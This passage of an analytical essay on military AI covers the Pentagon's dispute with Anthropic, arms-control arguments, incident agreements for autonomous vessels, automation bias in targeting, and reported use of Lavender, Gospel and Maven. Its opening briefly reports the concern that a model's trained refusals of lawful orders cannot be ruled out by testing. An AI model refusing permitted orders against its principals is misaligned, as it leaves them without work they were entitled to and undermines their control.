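Lin's finding addresses the fear that Anthropic could remotely switch Claude off. Refusals that training has built into the model are harder to rule out. Government lawyers told Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. This argument is awkward for a government that relies on weapons reviews, because if officials cannot tell by testing whether a model will refuse a lawful order, they will also struggle to tell whether it will attack the wrong people.

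Contract limits are a weak safeguard. Anthropic could not enforce its limits by technical means or see how the Pentagon used Claude, and a competitor was ready to replace the company. The January strategy requires "any lawful use" wording in all Pentagon AI contracts, and Trump's June memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policy.

### A lead over rivals who might cheat

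Hegseth wants to move quickly because he sees military AI as a race in which "speed wins". In the January strategy he asked for the newest commercial models to reach the armed forces within 30 days of their public release. He also ordered seven showcase projects. In one, Swarm Forge, elite units work with technology companies to test new ways of fighting with AI and against it. Another is to build AI agents for everything from campaign planning to carrying out strikes. Exercises that make no serious use of AI face a budget review. Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting AI to do what people intend. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes later plans for a command devoted to autonomous warfare, which Hegseth had proposed two months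 earlier.

The hope is that an enemy who expects to lose will not attack. The strategy barely develops this idea, but Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue for it at length in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank. They contend that a treaty would bind the United States, where courts enforce the law, while China's Communist Party would ignore it. They cite Germany's breaches of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's record on arms treaties. They add that China trails in advanced models and chips, so it would gain from any rule that slowed everyone down. They would instead deny China chips, chip-making tools and cloud access, and have the United States build as fast as possible.

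The intentions that Dodge and Hochberg attribute to China are their own interpretation, and China does not profess them. Their German example is also weaker than it looks. They acknowledge that other governments knew about the violations and lacked the will to respond, so better inspection would not have helped. They offer little argument for their claim that nobody could verify limits on AI, which appears in a section they say Claude largely wrote. Whether inspectors could detect violations depends a good deal on what the treaty limits. Dodge and Hochberg mostly argue against controls on AI as a whole, whereas a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would not restrict chips or language models.

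Their argument about one-sided restraint is still strong, although it also applies to the existing law of war. Armies often fight enemies who ignore that law, and hardly anyone who shares the Pentagon's view proposes scrapping it for that reason. The harm from a rival's cheating depends on what the other side has given up. A country could lose battles if it gave up drones that hunt infantry through heavy jamming, but it would lose little by giving up a weapon so unpredictable that its own troops would fear it. The worry about cheating is therefore a much better argument against the ICRC's proposed ban on anti-personnel weapons than against its proposed ban on unpredictable ones.

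### Russia, Israel, India and China

Other military powers also resist a treaty. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, which asked the secretary-general to collect states' views. Russia and India voted against it, China and Israel abstained, and the United States voted in favour.

Russia holds that existing law is sufficient and that each state should decide how to keep control of its own weapons. In a 2017 paper for the CCW, it called the lack of working examples of autonomous weapons the main problem in the discussion. That objection is hard to maintain now that its own V2U drones reportedly identify targets without an operator. Israel relies more on precision, and has told the CCW that autonomous functions can make strikes more accurate and reduce harm to civilians, provided that people exercise appropriate judgement when they design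 and use the weapons.

India is more concerned about access. It has warned against rules that would stigmatise technology with civilian uses or widen the gap between countries that have it and those that do not. It considers a binding treaty premature and wants the talks to stay in the CCW, where it can block a text.

China, unlike the other three, has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. Its definition is extremely narrow, covering only weapons that are lethal, operate with no human involvement from start to finish, cannot be switched off, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed what people expect of them. Dodge and Hochberg fear that China would sign a ban and then cheat, but it would have little need to cheat under this definition. Few generals would want a weapon that met all these criteria, and almost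 every weapon China might want to build would remain legal.

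## The case for limiting the most dangerous uses and managing the rest

Some analysts doubt that the major powers will accept a broad treaty, but also think existing law does too little to prevent accidents between them. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre make this case in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank. They treat AI as a general-purpose technology, which armed forces can use to recruit staff as well as to find targets. They still consider some uses dangerous enough to single out for limits, and argue that even hostile governments share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants.

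Horowitz and Scharre worry most about a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which each side cuts testing short because it fears the other will deploy first. But a weapon that passes every test can also cause a crisis. A naval officer can follow an order to defend the country's claims without starting a war, and can tell when the order no longer fits the situation, whereas an autonomous vessel does what its programmers foresaw. They wrote this before language models became good at interpreting such orders. A newer system might cope better, but the other side still could not tell what the vessel would do or whether anyone had ordered it to act.

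### Keeping people in charge of nuclear launches

Automatic nuclear launch is the clearest use to rule out. Horowitz and Scharre discuss an agreement that people must make every launch decision. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that principle when they met in November 2024. Such an agreement would forbid a "dead hand", a system that retaliates by itself if an attack kills the country's leaders. The Soviet Union reportedly built a partly automatic one called Perimeter.

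Such a system gives a government that fears a sudden strike on its capital less reason to launch on an ambiguous warning, because its leaders can be sure the country will retaliate even if they die. That government might sign the agreement and cheat, but Horowitz and Scharre think this would do the other signatories little harm, because most of them would keep people in charge of their own weapons anyway. They also consider a ban on uncrewed nuclear-armed submarines and aircraft, which no state had deployed as far as they knew in 2021.

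These limits are attractive because armed forces would give up so little by accepting them. For the same reason, the limits would change little about how armed forces use AI now. The more ambitious part of the proposal concerns conventional forces that operate close to each other.

### Rules for machines that meet

The model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after talks that began in 1967. It restricted dangerous manoeuvres and harassment between their ships, gave crews ways to signal what they were doing, and set up regular consultations, without requiring either navy to give up any ships.

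Horowitz and Scharre suggest a similar agreement for autonomous craft, especially in the air and at sea. Its great advantage is that rivals could check compliance by watching whether a drone keeps its distance, without having to inspect its software. Horowitz and Scharre also point to prize law, the old European rules on capturing ships in wartime. Captains then spent long periods at sea beyond their governments' control, so the rules settled in advance which ships they could attack, how ships should identify themselves, and what protection crews would have.

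An agreement could include several measures, which governments could also adopt separately.

With notification, a government tells its rival before sending autonomous craft into disputed waters or airspace. The rival can then ask how the craft will behave and warn its own forces.

Lights, paint or a radio broadcast can mark a craft as operating autonomously. This helps only if the marks are accurate, and a navy might be tempted to disguise an autonomous vessel as a crewed one so that an enemy hesitates to fire on it. Many craft also switch in and out of autonomous operation. Operators have sometimes caused accidents by misunderstanding what their own automated systems were doing, and a foreign captain who sees only a marking light would know much less than they did.

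Governments could agree on what counts as adequate testing for AI weapons, or publish their testing procedures without the results. Either step could ease the fear that a rival is cutting corners, although neither could be enforced. It might also make the rival's weapons more reliable, and Horowitz and Scharre leave open whether a reliable enemy weapon is worse than one prone to accidents.

**Hotlines** let officers or leaders ask at once whether an incident was deliberate. Washington and Moscow agreed to set one up in June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to create a channel for AI-related incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). It is unclear whether the AI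 channel would cover a clash between autonomous weapons.

**Geographic limits.** Governments could agree to keep autonomous craft out of places such as demilitarised zones, airliner routes and waters that two countries claim. The areas where this would help most are also the hardest to agree on, because a country that withdraws its craft may appear to be giving up its claim.

### Two patrol vessels at a reef

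Suppose two countries claim the same reef, and each sends an armed patrol vessel with no crew. The first country has programmed its vessel to block intruders by crossing in front of them. The second has programmed its vessel to hold course and treat any boat approaching fast within 200 metres as a suicide attack.

In a hypothetical case, two uncrewed vessels from different countries meet at night while radio jamming has cut both off from their operators. One turns across the other's bow, the second opens fire, and the first fires back. Both have worked as designed, but neither government can call its vessel off, and each has to guess whether the other ordered the attack. If they send warships to recover the wreckage, the next encounter will put sailors at risk.

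Under an incidents agreement, each government would notify the other of the patrol. Both vessels would carry a light and a radio beacon marking them as autonomous. A rule against crossing another vessel's bow at close range would keep the first vessel at a distance, where it could follow and film the intruder. Each vessel would fire only after the other side had fired, which Horowitz and Scharre call a "shoot-second posture". If one vessel still came too close, duty officers could use the hotline to find out whether it had a fault. If the two governments could agree on a geographic limit, it would keep both vessels away from the reef.

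The posture depends on software that can recognise an attack. A sensor fault, or a shot from a nearby fishing boat, might lead one vessel to fire at a rival that had done nothing, and the rival, following the same rule, would fire back. The agreement could reduce this risk by defining an attack narrowly, for instance as a hit that causes damage. Governments could accept waiting for such a hit before their vessel fired, because losing the vessel would cost only money, as Arkin said of robots at checkpoints. They would be much less willing to wait if the vessel were guarding a ship full of sailors.

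### Restraint a rival can see

Without waiting for an agreement, a country could announce that its autonomous vessels will return fire but never shoot first, and hope that others follow. It would be difficult, though, to get a rival to believe this.

Patell and Guest (2026) examine an extreme case of this problem in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They suppose that the United States may be about to develop AI powerful enough to threaten other countries' survival. A rival might fear this and attack first. The United States could try to prevent such a war by showing that it would not use its AI to threaten other countries in this way, even if it could.

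One method is to make breaking a promise harmful to whoever made it, which scholars of international relations call tying hands. A president who breaks a public pledge, for example, risks losing reputation at home and abroad. The pledge is credible only if even an aggressive government would lose more than it gained by breaking it. That may be true of ordinary promises, but the gain from overwhelming superiority could be enormous, and weaker countries might no longer be able to punish the government that broke its pledge. An aggressive government could therefore promise restraint, wait until it had the advantage, and attack. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem.

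Intentions can also change, a difficulty called the type shift problem. A sincere president cannot guarantee what the next one will do, or even be sure of resisting the temptation of so much power. Another option is therefore "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make aggression very difficult or impossible whatever a later government wanted.

Patell and Guest reach a more hopeful conclusion than these problems suggest, because real rivals would be uncertain. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would last. The United States then only has to reassure the rival enough that war looks like the worse choice. They note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes arranged its nuclear forces for stability, even though this made it less able to win a nuclear war.

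Promises about patrol vessels should be easier to believe. Breaking one might win a skirmish, but the rival would still have a navy and could retaliate. The harder problem is verification, because peaceful and aggressive software settings look the same from outside. A country could make its promise more credible by leaving missile launchers off its autonomous vessels, since passing ships could check for launchers and adding them later would take time. Written policy gives less reassurance because a government can replace it, as President Trump has ordered for the Pentagon's 2023 rules on autonomous weapons.

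### Slowing the models that armed forces buy

Related proposals would slow the development of the most capable AI models. Supporters mainly worry about losing control of AI, but the proposals also matter for weapons because armed forces increasingly rely on commercial models.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

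In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a series of steps, which could overlap, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democracies would then coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access.

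In November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and set "speed limits" on AI that improves itself. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next, and that the government could block training or releases. Amodei rejects a complete pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He also wants to keep export controls on China while seeking its cooperation on safety. He therefore shares Hegseth's wish to stay ahead, but thinks the United States can be more careful without losing its lead.

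The waiting period would affect weapons indirectly. It restricts the use of a new model in AI research, so the Pentagon could still receive that model immediately, but its successors would arrive later. This might delay the AI agents that Hegseth wants for planning campaigns. It would have little effect on drones that recognise vehicles with a small program on their own chips.

Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). It also put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling this "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is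 willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Even if self-improving AI needed six more generations to reach the dangerous level, which he considers optimistic, the waits would add only 12 weeks in total. The six-week delay is a bigger sacrifice and so a stronger signal, but foreign governments cannot easily see that a company has not started training. The evaluators could confirm it if those governments trusted them.

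David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argues that big laboratories can afford the fixed costs of compliance, but the many businesses that make small custom models cannot. He had already told CBS News that fears of AI harming people were becoming "a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

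The point about costs is fair if the law covers small models. Congress could exempt them, since Amodei's proposals are for frontier AI, but some small models are dangerous too. VandeHei and Allen mention safety advocates' concern about models that anyone can download and adapt. An exemption might also cover much of the software that steers weapons. The waiting period could still work even if Sacks's suspicion about motives is correct. The leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but by early December no new law had followed.

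### Respectability and crises

Supporters of a treaty fear that soft measures will make the weapons seem acceptable. Agreeing on how armed autonomous vessels should behave when they meet means accepting that navies will have them. Governments could cite such an agreement as proof that they are acting responsibly while they avoid negotiating a ban. Horowitz and Scharre partly concede this, warning that a broad code of conduct might weaken momentum for deeper cooperation.

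The Incidents at Sea Agreement gives some reason to doubt that a modest measure must crowd out an ambitious one, since the superpowers concluded it alongside their first limits on nuclear missiles. But both governments wanted those limits. A major power that wants to avoid a treaty can offer a code of conduct instead. This risk is smaller with a narrow rule about keeping a safe distance, because nobody could mistake it for a ban.

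A stronger objection from treaty supporters is that these measures mostly protect states from each other. A hotline between Washington and Beijing would not protect a family living next to a building that Gospel has flagged as a possible target. Better testing might help, but most of the programme would not change the law of proportionality.

Sceptics doubt that the measures would survive a real crisis, and the record partly supports them. The United States and China signed agreements in 1998 and 2014 to avoid incidents at sea and in the air, but the incidents continued. Rules on submarine warfare collapsed in the First World War because prize law required submarines to surface before attacking merchant ships, which exposed them to attack. Horowitz and Scharre infer that a good rule should leave each side worse off if it breaks it.

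Border agreements between India and China did not prevent deadly clashes in 2020. But soldiers on both sides generally kept to their understanding not to use firearms, which probably saved lives.

Autonomous craft might follow such a rule more reliably than angry soldiers, because a programmed limit holds however tense the situation becomes. But a government planning to attack could remove the limit with a software update, and its rival might not learn of the change until the attack began. Such rules can therefore make accidental war less likely but offer almost no protection against a deliberate attack.

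## How machine recommendations change a proportionality judgement

An officer considering a strike has to decide whether it would kill too many civilians. Armed forces were using collateral damage estimation to put numbers on part of that decision long before they had AI. Targeting software now supplies names, rankings and casualty figures for it much faster. The software's effect on the rule of proportionality depends on how the officer uses this information.

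### How planners estimate civilian harm

*No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2009) sets out the American procedure. The 2015 edition kept its main elements (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2015), and the next edition is classified, according to the trade publication Defense Daily. Planners work through up to five levels and stop once they find a way to attack that should leave nearby civilians unharmed. For the barn full of ammunition described earlier, they would proceed roughly as follows.

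1. They confirm that the barn is the right building and a lawful target. They check it against the no-strike list, a register of hospitals, schools and other protected sites, and map the civilian buildings around it.
2. They compare the distance to the nearest civilian building with the danger radius of a broad class of weapons.
3. If a farmhouse lies inside that radius, they look for a particular bomb or missile with a smaller one.
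4. If no weapon is small enough, they change how it arrives. A delayed fuse can make a bomb explode below ground, for example, which contains some of the blast.
5. If the farmhouse is still in danger, they estimate casualties. Standard tables give the number of people usually found in such a building by day and by night. Planners multiply this by the size of the building and by the share of occupants they expect the weapon to kill or injure.

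As an invented example, suppose the table gives three people per 100 square metres at night, the farmhouse measures 200 square metres, and planners expect the weapon to hurt half the occupants. The estimate is 3 × 2 × 0.5, or three casualties. If the daytime figure is one person per 100 square metres, the estimate falls to one, which is a reason to attack at noon. If the estimate exceeds the operation's limit, a more senior commander has to decide.

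Nobody has counted the people in this farmhouse, and a family sheltering relatives could easily double the figure. The method also leaves out weapon malfunctions, passers-by and secondary explosions. When the target is an ammunition store, the exploding shells may be the greatest danger to the neighbours.

The procedure does not quantify the barn's military value, so the commander has to judge it and decide whether three casualties would be excessive. The French armed forces' doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), accordingly calls its method "a decision-support tool rather than a restrictive framework". The legal standard for the decision is what a reasonable military commander would have concluded from the same information.

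### Dorsey's case against weighing by numbers

Dorsey, an international lawyer at Utrecht University, fears in *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025) that AI will shrink the part of the decision left to the commander. She developed the argument in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?* (2026), which traces the military's reliance on numbers to the Vietnam War. US officials scored villages on enemy presence and government control. The scores looked precise, but they rested on subjective reports and manipulated data. The underlying mistake was to treat whatever could not be measured as if it did not matter. Critics later named it the McNamara fallacy, after Robert McNamara, the defense secretary at the time.

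Dorsey's main modern example is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander needs higher approval. The United States set different values for different operations, sometimes as low as zero, and had dropped them from its doctrine by 2018. The cut-off determined who could approve a strike and was not meant to define what was lawful. Dorsey argues that it still shaped the legal judgement. For example, a commander with a limit of ten may stop asking whether seven deaths are justified.

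A limit can also lead commanders to take their legal duties in the wrong order. Dorsey holds that they must first take every feasible step to avoid the seven deaths, and should consider proportionality only for the harm that remains. A commander who sees at once that seven is below the limit of ten has less reason to look for a smaller bomb. She thinks AI makes this worse because it produces such figures quickly and for many more targets, and makes them look scientifically precise. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* likewise argues that AI is making the application of these rules more mechanical.

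Sarah Holewinski, Washington director of Human Rights Watch and a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, gave the best reply when she defended the cut-off values in comments reported by Defense Daily. Without something like them, she said, there is no "forcing mechanism" to make commanders discuss civilian casualties. A commander who has to record three expected civilian deaths cannot easily pretend that the farmhouse is empty. Dorsey would rather train commanders to compare new strikes with past ones, including both the expected and the actual results. That seems sensible, but she offers no evidence that such training would reduce civilian deaths.

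Some of her argument also rests on the limits of current software, such as its trouble with ambiguity and context. Better models will weaken that part, but they would not settle how many deaths are acceptable in destroying a store of shells.

### Automation bias

Dorsey describes several ways in which a recommendation could distort the commander's judgement. Researchers have tested one of these, automation bias, much more than the others. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that this bias can lead knowledgeable people into obvious errors. In 2003, failures in the US Patriot air-defence system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Crews habitually relied on the automated settings.

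*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports the largest experiment on military tasks. Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each participant saw ten aircraft and had seven or ten seconds for each. Participants answered and then, in most rounds, received advice that supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst. They could then change their answer, and did so 23% of the time.

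Reliance on the AI rose and then fell with knowledge of the technology. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% among those with a little more, and dropped to 16% among those with the most. People who got every practice round wrong changed more than a quarter of their answers, while those who got every round right changed 18% of theirs. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the chance of a change by less than two percentage points. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, so a changed answer could be an improvement. These figures measure how much people relied on the AI, not how often it misled them.

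For *What is Human in Judgment?*, the same two researchers and Laura Resnick Samotin repeated the test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they measured errors, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a picture guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of rounds, against 9.0% for the young civilians. When the researchers counted only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and knowledge of AI, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, whereas the young civilians barely distinguished between the two.

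That is encouraging for armies, although training may not be the cause. West Point selects its students, and the cadets took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was far more familiar. According to the study, both groups also rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. That figure may overstate distrust because, judging by the number of rounds, it appears to include people whose first answer already matched the advice and who had no reason to change it.

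People did much worse in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), where they had to tell enemy fighters from civilians in a simulation and decide whether to kill. A robot then disagreed with their choices at random. They reversed their decision in most of these cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. One likely reason for the difference is that the cadets could check the advice against a guide, whereas Holbrook's participants had to decide under uncertainty. An officer given a suspect's name based on phone call patterns is probably closer to the position of Holbrook's participants.

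People's own accounts of how they treat such advice are more reassuring. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical military decisions, participants often doubted the robot's moral understanding, and none mentioned following it blindly. But few people would admit to that, and some may not notice they are doing it.

More accurate software may not solve the problem. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?*, found that people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Officers who have seen a system get 200 targets right may be less alert when it gets the next one wrong.

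### Anchoring on a displayed number

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first figure one sees. Suppose a commander reads an estimate of three casualties and then learns that relatives have moved into the targeted farmhouse. The commander may raise the figure to four when eight would be reasonable. Rankings can have a similar effect on the other side of the proportionality comparison. A suspect may seem more important at the top of a ranked list than in an unordered one, which inflates the expected military advantage.

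Dorsey infers this from how people generally treat numbers, and does not cite experiments with casualty estimates. The aircraft tests cannot provide that evidence, because participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice. In a headquarters, officers often see the machine's output first, so the tests may understate how strongly it influences them.

### Less time for each target

*What is Human in Judgment?* recounts that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven system with twenty people to match a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A smaller cell has fewer people who could notice a mistake.

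When software proposes more targets, the time spent reviewing each one can shrink even if no one decides to lower the standard. A legal adviser who works ten hours a day can spend an hour on each of ten proposed targets. If software raises the number to a hundred, the adviser has six minutes for each. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* describes the same danger for a fighter pilot who supervises armed drones. If the drones' AI rapidly produces a list of targets, the pilot may overlook a civilian aircraft wrongly tagged as a threat.

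An army could also use the time it saves to check targets more carefully. Analysts who no longer search thousands of images for trucks have more hours to find out who lives next to a target. They are unlikely to do so if their commander judges them by the number of targets they produce.

### Recommendations without reasons

An analyst who proposes a barn as a target can explain that trucks visit it every night, and an officer can ask whether they are collecting milk. A neural network might give the barn a score of 0.9 because of the trucks, the shape of the roof or a coincidence in its training images, and the officer usually cannot tell which.

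This affects proportionality as well as identification, because the expected advantage depends on how likely the barn is to contain shells. Suppose the officer reads 0.9 as a 90% chance, but only 60% of buildings with that score are ammunition stores. The officer will then overestimate the expected advantage by half.

A screen may also show three courses of action with no indication of how the software chose them or what it left out. One of the omitted options might have spared the farmhouse. Dorsey also worries that officers who rarely have to reason through a strike will lose the ability to do so. She points to a study in which doctors who had worked with AI became worse at detecting cancer.

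### When every strike passes the test

In a hypothetical campaign of 500 strikes, planners expect three civilian deaths from each strike, and each time the commander reasonably decides that the target justifies them. The expected total is 1,500 deaths. Nobody weighs that total at any step in the procedure, because planners estimate harm target by target and the proportionality rule applies to each attack separately.

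Even if each of the 500 strikes is proportionate on its own, all of them together may not be, because military advantages often don't add up the way deaths do. Destroying the first ammunition store may stop an offensive, while destroying the four-hundredth, after the enemy has scattered its supplies, may achieve very little. A careful commander would lower the value assigned to each store as the campaign went on, but a value fixed at the start would not reflect that change. Some harm also appears only in the total. A district can keep a clinic working after losing one doctor, but not after losing all of them.

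This gap in the procedure existed before AI. But if an army's staff could prepare only 50 such strikes in the same period, the expected total would be 150. Software that lets them prepare 500 raises that total tenfold without changing the result of any single test.

Small errors in the estimates also add up when they consistently run in the same direction. Over 500 strikes, errors of one death too many or too few largely cancel out if planners make both equally often. But if planners consistently underestimate and the true average is four deaths per strike, the campaign kills 2,000 people, more than they expected, although no single estimate looks badly wrong. Defense Daily quotes an argument for recalibrating the US method to correct such systematic errors, including overestimates that needlessly hold commanders back. The Pentagon has answered that its method is rigorous and that it routinely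 updates the method with analysis of past strikes.

Dorsey wants armies to compare each estimate with the harm they find afterwards and use the result in later decisions. She bases this partly on the duty in Article 57 to take "constant care" to spare civilians. That duty covers military operations generally, so it is probably a better legal basis for weighing a campaign's total harm than the proportionality rule, which applies to one attack at a time.

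### Checking that the target is the right one

The discussion so far has assumed that every target is genuine. If an army misidentifies 1% of its targets, it should expect to hit ten wrong ones in 1,000 strikes. If the mistakes are independent, the number will usually fall between four and sixteen, and the chance of none is about 1 in 23,000. If each strike also kills three bystanders, the mistaken strikes will kill about thirty bystanders for no military advantage. But software errors are often not independent, because a model that mistakes one type of farm vehicle for a rocket launcher may repeat the mistake wherever farmers use that vehicle.

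Software that misclassifies 1% of the people it screens can also produce a list on which half the names are civilians. Suppose it screens 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are fighters. If it wrongly flags 1% of the civilians and misses 1% of the fighters, its list contains 990 civilians and 990 fighters. If reviewers then remove nine-tenths of the civilians and none of the fighters, 99 civilians remain, or one name in eleven. An army that knows only the software's error rate therefore cannot tell what share of its final list is civilian, because that also depends on how many of the people screened are fighters and how well reviewers catch mistakes.

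*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) divides the Article 57 duty to verify targets into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target may lawfully be attacked, and singling out the actual person or object. Verification has to come before the proportionality judgement, because a commander may weigh civilian harm against military advantage only if the target is lawful.

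A decision-support system can gather much of the information and propose a particular building as a target, and an officer can still make the legal decision. But it is harder for the officer to assess how reliable the recommendation is, because they may not know what it was based on.

Sari, writing about autonomous weapons, argues that because the duty concerns the actual target, nobody can fully carry it out when activating a weapon that has yet to find one. The operator therefore cannot complete the proportionality assessment then either. This conflicts with the ICRC's view that users must ensure in advance that every possible strike would be lawful. If Sari is right, part of the verification has to happen after launch, and when no person is in contact with the weapon, only the weapon can do it. Supporters of autonomous weapons could take this as a reason to let machines perform some legal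 checks, while opponents could use it to argue for requiring a radio link.

### Designs that help

Dorsey accepts that AI can help armed forces protect civilians, and some software designs address the problems she describes. The Digital Imagery Exploitation Engine, a US planning tool, already helps planners locate targets, choose weapons and estimate collateral damage, and it produces graphics for a database. Investigators can compare its estimate with the outcome, but they may not have the officer's reasons for approving the strike. The table sets out designs that could do more.

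| Design | How it could help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Casualty estimates that use recent video as well as standard tables | Planners notice that more people than usual are in a building | Cameras cannot see people indoors |
| An automatic check against the no-strike list before approval | Staff in a hurry are less likely to miss a hospital | The list may not include a clinic that opened last week |
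| A screen that hides the machine's estimate until the officer enters one | The officer starts from an independent judgement | Officers may enter a careless guess |
| A range of casualties in place of a single figure | The uncertainty is visible | Officers may look only at the middle of the range |
| A required note of the evidence for approval and the alternatives considered | Investigators can review the reasoning | Staff may paste in standard wording |

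An explanation can supply the reasons a recommendation lacks, but it can also lead people to trust the recommendation when they shouldn't. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites research in which simplistic explanations, and ones that took a lot of effort to follow, made misplaced trust more likely. The most effective designs got users to check the output independently. Dorsey similarly wants fixed points in the process at which people must stop and deliberate. These checks and pauses take time, so an army that bought the software to approve targets faster will be tempted to leave them out.

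## What the wars in Gaza and Iran show about civilian harm

The best-documented uses of targeting software are by Israel in Gaza from October 2023 and by the United States in Iran from February 2026. Neither government has published the records that would show how officers used the software. Most of the evidence comes from journalists' interviews with current and former staff, many of them anonymous.

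### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

The IDF's Gospel system, called Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings to attack. Aviv Kochavi, who commanded the IDF until January 2023, said in an interview that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that during the fighting of May 2021 the system produced 100 a day. The army attacked about half of them. These numbers measure the system's output, not how many of the buildings were lawful targets or how many people were inside.

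The main source on Lavender is a 2024 investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham for the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war told him that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. In the first weeks of the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected fighters. Officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man.

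The officers estimated that about 10% of the names on the list were wrong, based on an army check of several hundred. If that rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 were wrong. Police officers, relatives of fighters and people using a fighter's old phone could all be listed by mistake. Checking the target's sex would have caught few of these errors, because male civilians would also pass. The IDF has not said how many of the 37,000 people it attacked.

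According to the same officers, the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior fighter in those weeks, and on several occasions more than 100 in a strike on a senior commander. The New York Times reported separately in December 2024 that an order of 7 October 2023, issued hours after Hamas attacked Israel, let mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike. The limit had rarely reached ten in earlier wars in Gaza. A second order the next day capped the number of civilians endangered by all strikes at 500 a day, a rare example of a limit on a whole campaign, but commanders dropped it two days later.

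The estimates that officers compared with these limits were also unreliable. Abraham's sources said that software took the number of people who lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly fled. If half the neighbours had left, a house of ten counted as a house of five. This method may be right on average but badly wrong for the houses the army hit. The army often struck after a tracking program showed that the wanted man had come home, and if he was still going home at night, his family had probably stayed.

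The IDF rejects much of this account. It told the journalists that it uses no AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and said that analysts must independently check each target. It also said it does not strike when it expects excessive civilian harm. Both accounts may be partly true, since an army can require an independent check and officers under pressure can still spend only 20 seconds on it. Only the approval records would show how often that happened.

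Even if the officers are right about everything, commanders set the limit of 20, not the software. With a limit of zero, the same list would have led to far fewer deaths. Lavender probably mattered more for the number of strikes, because an army that accepts 20 civilian deaths for a junior fighter can use that permission only as often as it can find junior fighters.

### Maven and the pace of the Iran campaign

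The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US planners used the Maven Smart System, which began in 2017 as software for sorting drone footage. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that by then Maven combined radar signals, imagery and intercepted messages into one picture, found the unit best placed to hit a target, and suggested a weapon and a line of attack. After a strike, it could use damage reports to produce a new target list within minutes. Anthropic's Claude was used alongside Maven. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude helped identify points of interest but did not create targets directly.

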